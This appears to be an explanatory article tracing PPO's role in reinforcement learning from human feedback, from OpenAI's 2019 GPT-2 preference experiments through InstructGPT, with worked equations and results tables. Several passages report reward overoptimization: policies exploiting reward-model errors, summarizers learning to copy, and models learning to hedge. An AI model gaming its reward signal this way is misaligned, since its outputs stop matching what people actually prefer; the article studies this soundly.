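# The rise and decline of PPO as the default optimizer for language model alignment

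## What PPO does when a language model learns from preferences

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm from OpenAI. Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error: the system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. From 2019 OpenAI applied it to language models, using a reward fitted to people's choices between texts, and within a few years it was the usual last stage in turning a text predictor into an assistant. Two later methods have since replaced it in much of this work. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, trains on preferences without trial and error. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek made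 popular with its reasoning models, keeps much of PPO but drops one of its networks, so the extent of PPO's decline depends on which part of it is meant.

### The three-stage recipe

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Pretraining on internet text makes it good at continuing text, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to train the model to do what users ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the standard form of RLHF in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as the starting model.

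They began with supervised fine-tuning: contractors wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next came a reward model. Labelers saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so the number of comparisons was far larger than the number of prompts. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

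$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores is the log odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, so a gap of 1 means a 73 percent chance. The loss depends only on this gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

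The last stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 more prompts without human labels, because the reward model now scored the responses.

This last stage needs a special algorithm because neither more imitation nor ordinary neural network training would work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that an imitation loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it pushes the model to copy bad demonstrations along with good ones. A reward model can register such differences, but it only grades text that the language model has already written. Ordinary training traces an error back to the weights through smooth steps, and it can't trace the grade back this way because the language model writes by sampling discrete tokens, which do not change smoothly with its weights.

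The simplest way around the problem is best-of-n, which involves no training. The model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to see how the quality of summaries changed as they optimized harder against different scoring rules. The KL divergence, the standard measure of distance between two probability distributions, between best-of-n and the original model is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For 16 responses that is 1.8. A distance of 8 would take around 8,000 responses for every prompt, each time someone uses the model. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses, called rejection sampling, moves that computation into training. PPO adjusts the model after every batch of responses and learns from the poor ones as well as the best.

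### One round of PPO

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy. PPO trains it in rounds, and each round begins with the current policy writing new responses, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts. This makes the training online, whereas offline training uses a fixed dataset. Stiennon and colleagues trained their 6.7-billion-parameter model on a million rollouts in batches of 256, or about 3,900 rounds.

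The reward model scores each finished response, and the training program then subtracts a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy drifts from where it started:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The policy is $\pi$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the supervised model, frozen before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05. Suppose the policy gives a response 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so the penalty is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and a score of 1.1 becomes a reward of 1.0.

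Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and optimizing against it exploits its errors. Their experiments support this concern. As they weakened the penalty, labelers at first liked the summaries better. Past a point, labelers' preference for the summaries fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

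The penalty is part of the reward, so other optimizers can maximize the same quantity. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes a rival algorithm and runs PPO as a baseline on the summarization task, sets the penalty coefficient to 0.05 for both PPO and several competitors.

A response of several hundred tokens gets a single reward, which doesn't show how much each token contributed. To estimate this, PPO uses another network, called the critic or value model, that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. If its prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a particular token, that token probably helped.

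An advantage expresses this as a number for each token, namely how much better things turned out than the critic expected. The usual way to compute it is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the one-step error at each position $t$:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

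where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before token $t$, $r_t$ is any reward paid right after that token, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Language model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, meaning no discount. The advantage adds up the current error and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

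Suppose the critic predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 before the three tokens of an answer, and the finished answer earns a reward of 1. For simplicity, the whole reward, including the KL penalty, arrives at the end, although Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty token by token. The one-step errors are 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and, because nothing remains to predict after the last token, 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, working backwards gives an advantage of 0.3 for the third token, 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.585 for the second, and 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.585, or about 0.756, for the first.

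| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 (one-step error only) | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The outer columns show what $\lambda$ controls. At 1, a token's advantage is the reward received minus the critic's prediction at that point. This estimate is right on average even if the critic is poor, but it is noisy because it depends on all the random choices that followed the token. At 0, the estimate uses the critic's next prediction in place of the reward that eventually arrived, a practice called bootstrapping. This reduces the noise, but any error in the critic goes straight into the update. Schulman and colleagues considered such bias the worse problem, since more data can compensate for noise, but a biased method can settle on a bad solution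 however much data it gets.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with a value of 0.95, the weight on the actual outcome at the early steps shrinks as the response grows. The weight stays close to 1 over three tokens, but for the first token of a 48-token summary it is 0.95 to the 47th power, or about 9 percent. For a 1,000-token answer it is practically zero, so training for the early tokens relies almost entirely on the critic's predictions. A setting that suited short summaries therefore depends heavily on the critic when models write long responses.

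With an advantage for every token, PPO can update the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the policy now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the response. The clipped objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2, so that the clip function confines the ratio to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the policy gave the first token of the example a probability of 0.20 when it wrote the answer, and a few updates have raised this to 0.27. The ratio is 1.35. Without clipping, the token would contribute 1.35 × 0.756 = 1.02 to the objective. The clip holds the ratio at 1.2, the contribution comes to 0.91, and the minimum picks 0.91. Pushing the probability higher still would leave the contribution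 at 0.91, so this token gives no further push in that direction. (Nothing drags the probability back down to 0.24 either. The clip only removes the incentive to go on.)

Because PPO takes the minimum of the two terms, it ignores a large change in a token's probability only when that change would raise the objective. Suppose the same token had an advantage of −0.5, but an update had wrongly raised its probability, to a ratio of 1.35. The unclipped term would be −0.675 and the clipped term −0.6. The minimum is −0.675, which still changes with the ratio, so training continues to push the probability down.

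In 2017, Schulman and colleagues compared versions of this objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Removing the clip averaged −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. This is good evidence that something must restrain the updates, at least on these tasks, but weak evidence about language models, because the robots' networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units each and a pretrained language model already works when this training starts.

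The clip and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes, but they measure change from different starting points. The clip compares the policy with its own version at the start of the current round, so the comparison point moves every round. The KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference model. Without the penalty, the policy could move very far from its starting point over hundreds of rounds, even if each round's change stayed well within the clip.

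PPO trains the critic in the same round, reducing the squared gap between its prediction and a target at each position. The target is the advantage plus the critic's earlier prediction, which gives about 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00 in the example. All three targets are near 1, so the critic will predict a higher value the next time an answer begins this way.

PPO then goes over the same batch again. Four passes were standard from early on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used four per batch, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same. The program then discards the batch, and the policy generates a new one.

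### Four models in memory

PPO uses four networks. The policy and the critic are trained, while the reference model and the reward model stay frozen. A frozen network needs memory only for its weights. A network in training also needs memory for a gradient and, with the common Adam optimizer, two running averages per weight, so it takes roughly four times the space. Stiennon and colleagues kept the reward model, policy and critic at the same size, and the reference model is always the same size as the policy. With 6.7 billion parameters per network stored as 32-bit numbers, each frozen network takes roughly 27 GB and each trained network roughly 107 GB, for a total of about 268 GB.

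| Model | Work in each round | In training? | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses, then learns from them | Yes | 107 GB |
| Reference model | Gives its probabilities for the KL penalty | No | 27 GB |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | No | 27 GB |
| Critic | Predicts the reward at every token, then learns | Yes | 107 GB |

These figures would be smaller at lower precision, and they leave out the intermediate results of the computation. The proportions matter more than the totals. The critic takes as much memory as the policy, and 40 percent of the total. Time divides differently. Writing responses is slow because the policy must produce them token by token, whereas the other three networks can read a finished response in one pass. The policy and critic then need repeated training passes. Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning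 for the 6.7-billion model took about 320 GPU-days.

The 2017 version of PPO allowed the policy and critic to share a network. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because updates to the critic could otherwise damage the pretrained policy early in training. They initialized the critic with the reward model's weights so that it would start with some information about what makes a good summary.

The critic need not be large. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout, even with a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for a critic. By the count above, a 6-billion-parameter critic takes up less than 3 percent of the memory when the policy has 175 billion parameters. Developers who complain about the resources a critic needs are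 usually thinking of one as large as the policy.

### Which parts are PPO

The clipped objective, the critic with its GAE advantages, and the repeated passes over each batch come from PPO itself. The reward model, the KL penalty, and the reference model belong to RLHF, and a developer can keep them while changing the optimizer.

The clip and the repeated passes depend on each other. At the start of a round, the policy is still the one that generated the responses, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect. The clip can matter only after an update has changed the policy and training reuses the same responses. If a developer makes a single update per batch, with the same policy for generation and learning, removing the clip changes nothing. The critic is independent of both. It supplies the advantages, but the same formula works with advantages from any other source.

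DPO, a later method, keeps none of PPO's three parts. GRPO, also later, keeps the clipped objective but replaces the critic with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, so every token of a response gets the same advantage. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers have largely abandoned the critic since DeepSeek's success with GRPO, citing its memory use, the simpler code without it and its unreliable predictions, but no problem with the clipped objective.

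The clip has also been losing ground. When Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO across more than 1,200 training runs, they gave both methods an objective already in use elsewhere. Instead of clipping a token's probability ratio as PPO does, it masks out the token if the ratio leaves a set range (0.5 to 5 in their runs). Their version of PPO therefore has a critic and GAE but no clipping, while GRPO as DeepSeek introduced it has the clip but is considered PPO's replacement. The name PPO increasingly refers to the use of a critic, so a claim that developers dropped PPO or went back to it is often a claim about the critic alone.

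## OpenAI's first preference experiments, 2019 and 2020

A month before OpenAI published PPO, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched two video clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot or player to earn a high predicted reward. Both processes ran at the same time, so the reward model kept changing as new comparisons came in.

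On eight robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the tasks' true scores. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the method matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games and fell short on others, and in Q\*bert the player never learned to beat the first level. The method could also teach behavior that nobody had written a score for, such as backflips, which a one-legged robot learned from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

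Christiano and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. Like PPO, both are policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that turned out well. The team wrote that any algorithm suited to the domain could have maximized the predicted reward, but they preferred methods that could handle the reward changing during training. They cited an earlier success with policy gradients on such problems and ran no comparison of their own.

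A month later, Schulman and colleagues presented PPO as an improvement on both. TRPO puts a hard limit on how far each update can move the policy, which takes a complicated calculation to enforce. PPO was meant to be as reliable with ordinary gradient steps. It beat TRPO and A2C on almost all of the robotics tasks. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30, the more complicated ACER in 18, and A2C in 1. At the end of training, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. The 2017 evidence favored PPO over the two algorithms that Christiano and colleagues had used, but all of it came from networks trained from scratch on games and movement.

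### Style and summaries with GPT-2, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model. In two style tasks, the model continued a book excerpt, and labelers favored either a happy mood or vivid physical description. In the other two tasks, it summarized either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or Reddit posts. Labelers from Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and chose the best.

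The team used PPO2, the version of PPO in OpenAI's public reinforcement learning library, Baselines. Each run used two million responses, in about 1,950 batches of 1,024 for style and about 3,900 batches of 512 for summaries. The team set the discount to 1, made four passes over each batch and changed the learning rate, but left PPO's other settings at the library's defaults.

The KL penalty had an extra job in the style tasks. Labelers judged only mood or description, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the model produced strings of disconnected words, in one sample "easily" three times in a row. The strength of the penalty was awkward to set, because runs with the same coefficient $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed the distance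 they wanted and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

OpenAI set the target KL divergence at 10 for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. With a target of 10, a measured divergence of 11 gives an error of 0.1, and $\beta$ rises by 1 percent. A divergence of 15 would give an error of 0.5, but the clip limits it to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2 percent. Doubling $\beta$ would take 35 such steps in a row, which is slow enough to keep one noisy batch from upsetting the run. For summaries, OpenAI went back to a fixed coefficient of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

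One of their experiments measured how well PPO did its job as an optimizer. They replaced the labelers with a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, and used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. With a known reward, there is a formula for the best possible policy at a given penalty:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

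The optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. With $\beta$ at 0.5, for example, each extra point of reward multiplies that factor by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling and compared it with the reward PPO reached at the same KL divergence. After two million responses, the number used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap. The test gives some indication of how long PPO needs to train, but it included no other algorithm, and the estimate was possible only at small distances from the original model.

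On the style tasks, labelers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 human comparisons over the untuned one 88 percent of the time for sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness. They preferred the sentiment model 77 percent of the time over one trained with PPO on the review classifier, so for this task human choices were a better source of reward than a ready-made sentiment score. Training on four times as many comparisons made no clear difference.

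The summarization experiments used up to 60,000 labels, and their results were harder to interpret. The table gives the share of texts for which most labelers preferred the summary from the model trained on 60,000 labels.

| Preferred over | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 with supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
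| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues found it suspicious that their model beat human writers 96 percent of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post. The model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent of the time on news. They called such models "smart copiers" because the copying was selective. The model reproduced the first three words of 28 percent of Reddit posts, but of only 0.2 percent of those that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay".

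Copying made the summaries more accurate. When the team checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model, which paraphrased badly and often swapped names. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying, and they could work fast by checking only for copied sentences. Agreement on the best output was low: two authors made the same choice about 60 percent of the time, but an author and a labeler did so only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

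Ziegler and colleagues thought that data quality was the limiting factor and that collecting labels during training had made it worse. In the main summarization runs, labelers compared new outputs while PPO was running, and the program retrained the reward model 19 times. Labelers preferred the resulting model to one trained on labels collected in advance about 65 percent of the time, though the gap may be partly noise, since the team lacked the resources to repeat runs. The team often discovered bad labels only after a run had used them, and a bug in any part of the system broke all of it. One bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model stayed fluent, but training pushed it toward the text labelers liked least, which was sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep and did not stop the run, and the model wrote only sexually explicit text until training finished.

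They concluded that it would be better to collect labels in large batches and keep the reward model frozen while PPO ran.

### Better labels and larger models, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, many of them from the same team, followed that plan. They trained labelers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dropped the weakest performers. Labelers now compared two summaries at a time. On a subset of these comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons. The researchers trained their models only on Reddit posts, because a summary made of a news article's first three sentences is hard to beat.

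The 2020 models were larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters in the style of GPT-3, and reinforcement learning started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried starting this way. The resulting model copied far less, but their labelers preferred the model that only copied 80 percent of the time on Reddit and 74 percent on news. The 2020 work used the same starting point with new labelers and a new task definition.

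Labelers preferred the small model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached roughly 70 percent, or about 65 percent after a correction for length, since the trained models had learned to write longer summaries within the 48-token limit. In a separate rating, 45 percent of its summaries got the top mark for overall quality, compared with 23 percent of the human summaries and 20 percent of the supervised model's. About 46 percent of its word pairs also appeared in the post, slightly less than for the supervised model, so its advantage did not come from copying. Without any training on news, it summarized news articles almost as well as a model of equal size that had been fine-tuned to do so.

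These are strong results for RLHF as a whole, but they don't isolate PPO's contribution, because Stiennon and colleagues changed the labels, the model size, the starting point and the task at once. They also acknowledged that the comparison with supervised learning was uneven. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the human comparisons, and the team lacked the resources to spend as much time collecting good demonstrations for the supervised model.

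"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) tested one change inside PPO, a critic with its own network. It earned clearly higher reward than the network Ziegler and colleagues had used, which the policy and critic shared. The full-sized critic that later developers complained about originated with this change.

The KL penalty remained hard to steer. Stiennon and colleagues used a fixed coefficient instead of the controller, and in three runs of the 1.3-billion model against the same reward model, small changes in the coefficient had large effects:

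| Penalty coefficient β | KL divergence from the supervised model |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving the penalty moved the model five times as far. Still weaker penalties led to the decline in summary quality described in the previous section, and at least one policy ended at a divergence of 250. That experiment used an earlier reward model trained on less data, so the final one may have held up longer, but it also had weaknesses. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher about two-thirds of the time, compared with three-quarters for other people. It also failed to reliably penalize some obvious tricks, scoring a post's title repeated twice above the title alone about 40 percent of the time.

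This problem also occurred without PPO. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n, with up to 2,048 summaries per post, to optimize against ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Human preference for the summaries peaked sooner and at a lower level than with any of the learned reward models. Optimizing a poor scoring rule hard enough leads to poor text, even when the optimizer only picks the highest-scoring summary.

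"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested only one alternative to PPO against the same reward models, which was best-of-n. It reports that at equal average reward, labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be about equally good, but it does not include the data. PPO moved farther from the supervised model to reach the same reward. The largest listed best-of-n policy, which picked from 512 summaries, had a divergence of 5.2 from the supervised model, compared with 18.0 for the final 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model. On this evidence, PPO's summaries were no better than those from best-of-n, but they took much less computation to produce.

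Stiennon and colleagues listed the compute needed for training as a limitation of their work, since their larger model took 320 GPU-days. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had trained an Atari player in about a day on a machine with one GPU, for roughly 25 dollars, less than the human labels cost.

### Why PPO

Neither language paper gives a reason for using PPO. Ziegler and colleagues name it as a step in their procedure, and Stiennon and colleagues write only that they optimize the reward with reinforcement learning, "specifically with the PPO algorithm". Neither paper compares PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm, so neither is evidence that it was the best choice for language models.

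*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, quotes a blog post in which OpenAI said PPO had become its default reinforcement learning algorithm "because of its ease of use and good performance". Ziegler and colleagues used the existing code with mostly default settings, and described their whole approach as a straightforward application of reward learning, without techniques built for a particular task. The projects also had researchers in common. Alec Radford was an author of the PPO paper and of both language papers, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had worked on the 2017 preference experiments.

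The team therefore probably used PPO because it was OpenAI's standard tool. This is an inference, but other possible technical reasons fit the experiments only in part. Christiano and colleagues had wanted an algorithm that could cope with a changing reward. That would apply to the 2019 summarization runs, where the reward model changed 19 times, but not to the style runs with labels collected in advance or to the 2020 work, where the reward model stayed fixed throughout each run.

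Schulman and colleagues had also criticized TRPO because it does not work with dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) or with a network shared between policy and critic. Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy without dropout, and a year later Stiennon and colleagues separated the networks, so by 2020 neither objection applied. PPO was still simpler because it needs only ordinary gradient steps, which probably mattered more with billions of parameters than with the small networks of 2017. Its repeated passes over each batch are also attractive when the policy has to write every response token by token, although neither team tested whether four passes were better than one.

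OpenAI had alternatives to PPO in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had trained dialogue models on signs of human approval using a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action. Schulman and colleagues had dismissed Q-learning with neural networks as poorly understood and prone to fail on simple problems, which may have made it unappealing at OpenAI. Neither language paper reports trying it.

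The first results also gave the team little reason to try another optimizer. Ziegler and colleagues attributed their summarization models' copying to the labels, and the measured gap between PPO and the ideal policy shrank with more training. In the next paper, Stiennon and colleagues fixed the labels and got summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. They kept PPO and set the learning rates after "small amounts of experimentation".

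## InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2022

By 2020 OpenAI had used PPO to train models whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the same three stages, supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO, to almost anything a customer might ask GPT-3 to do. They described the resulting models, called InstructGPT, in a March 2022 paper, and other developers adopted their method as a starting point. They reported strong human ratings, a way to repair abilities that PPO had damaged, and a need for compute that looked small next to pretraining. They did not compare PPO with another way of optimizing against the reward model. Three months earlier, other researchers at OpenAI had published such a comparison for a different task, in which PPO performed worse than the alternative.

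### Prompts from customers, rankings from contractors

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its API and let customers try early instruction-following models on a web page called the Playground. Most of the project's prompts came from the Playground, where a recurring notice told customers that OpenAI could train on their data. The team took at most 200 prompts from each user and split the data by user, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Users of the ordinary GPT-3 models rarely wrote plain instructions, so the labelers wrote the first prompts themselves.

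The training sets for demonstrations (about 13,000 prompts) and rankings (33,000) included prompts from both labelers and customers, while the 31,000 prompts for PPO came only from customers. Of the customers' prompts in the ranking set, 46 percent were requests to generate text, 12 percent were open questions and 11 percent were requests for ideas. Summarization, the only task in OpenAI's 2020 work, made up 4 percent.

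About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses. They had passed a screening test that measured how well they recognized sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers' judgments. Two labelers agreed about 73 percent of the time, the same rate that researchers had reached with each other on summaries in 2020. Most comparisons had only one labeler. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their models had learned the preferences of these contractors and of the researchers who wrote the labeling instructions, rather than any broader human values.

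Labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, even when a user asked for something harmful, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. PPO therefore optimized a somewhat different standard from the one used to evaluate the models, and in most cases the models followed harmful instructions.

### A lighter version of PPO

The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each PPO run used 256,000 responses, a quarter of the number Stiennon and colleagues had used for their 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer. A run had 500 batches of 512 responses, and the policy answered each prompt about eight times.

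The program also made only one pass over each batch, where the earlier language projects had made four. It split the batch into eight parts and updated the policy after each, so the clip could still act on the later parts, but there was much less policy change for it to limit than over four passes. The training described in the paper that made PPO the standard choice therefore left out one of the algorithm's characteristic features, the repeated use of each batch.

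The remaining settings were close to those of 2020. The clip ratio stayed at 0.2, and the KL coefficient was 0.02. Labelers rated models poorly when they were trained with no KL penalty or with a coefficient of 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. In tests on the two smaller model sizes, every plain PPO run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

### What the labelers preferred

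Labelers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions.

The test prompts came from people using instruction-following models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team repeated the test on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change much. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

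These comparisons show the value of the whole recipe, since GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more informative about PPO. InstructGPT won about 73 percent of the time against a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on the labelers' demonstrations. The team had taken care with this baseline, training it for 16 passes over the demonstrations and selecting it by its reward model score. But the large margin reflects PPO together with everything else added after supervised fine-tuning, including the rankings, the reward model and the mixing of pretraining text described below.

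Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. The resulting models beat the supervised baseline only 30 and 27 percent of the time, respectively. The team noted that classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of customers' requests but most of the two collections. On this evidence, the choice of training data mattered at least as much as the choice of optimizer.

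On requests where the model should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also followed explicit constraints more reliably. One of its flaws was hedging at length on simple questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain knowledge, so the reward model learned to score hedging highly and PPO optimized for it.

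### The benchmarks that got worse

Plain PPO lowered the models' scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would therefore prefer more capable models without this training.

Their repair was a variant called PPO-ptx, which keeps the model practicing its original task of predicting internet text while PPO trains it on preferences. Its objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

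$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first term is the reward with its KL penalty, as before. The second is the ordinary pretraining objective, where $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and $\log \pi(z)$ rises as the policy gives that passage a higher probability. The coefficient $\kappa$ sets the weight of this second term. For each small batch, the program computes one gradient from PPO and another from the pretraining text, then updates the policy with their sum.

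The team set $\kappa$ to 27.8 for all three model sizes and used eight pretraining passages for every response, about two million in all. This doubled the training time. The published InstructGPT models are PPO-ptx models.

The table shows how well the repair worked for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires counting and arithmetic. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a description. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

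| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no worked examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with worked examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no worked examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with worked examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no worked examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with worked examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
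| HellaSwag, no worked examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with worked examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With worked examples in the prompt, PPO cost the model almost 18 points on SQuADv2, and mixing in pretraining text won all of them back. On HellaSwag, the repaired model beat GPT-3. Translation recovered most of its loss. DROP without examples hardly recovered at all, and there the supervised model had already lost nearly as much as the PPO model. Demonstration training may therefore account for most of that loss. (The comparison is not exact, because PPO started from a different supervised model, trained for two passes with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in.)

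As an alternative, the team tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the coefficient to 2.0, 100 times its normal value. The model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and its reward fell sharply. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. A likely explanation is that the KL penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts seldom require, whereas the pretraining text covers a much wider range.

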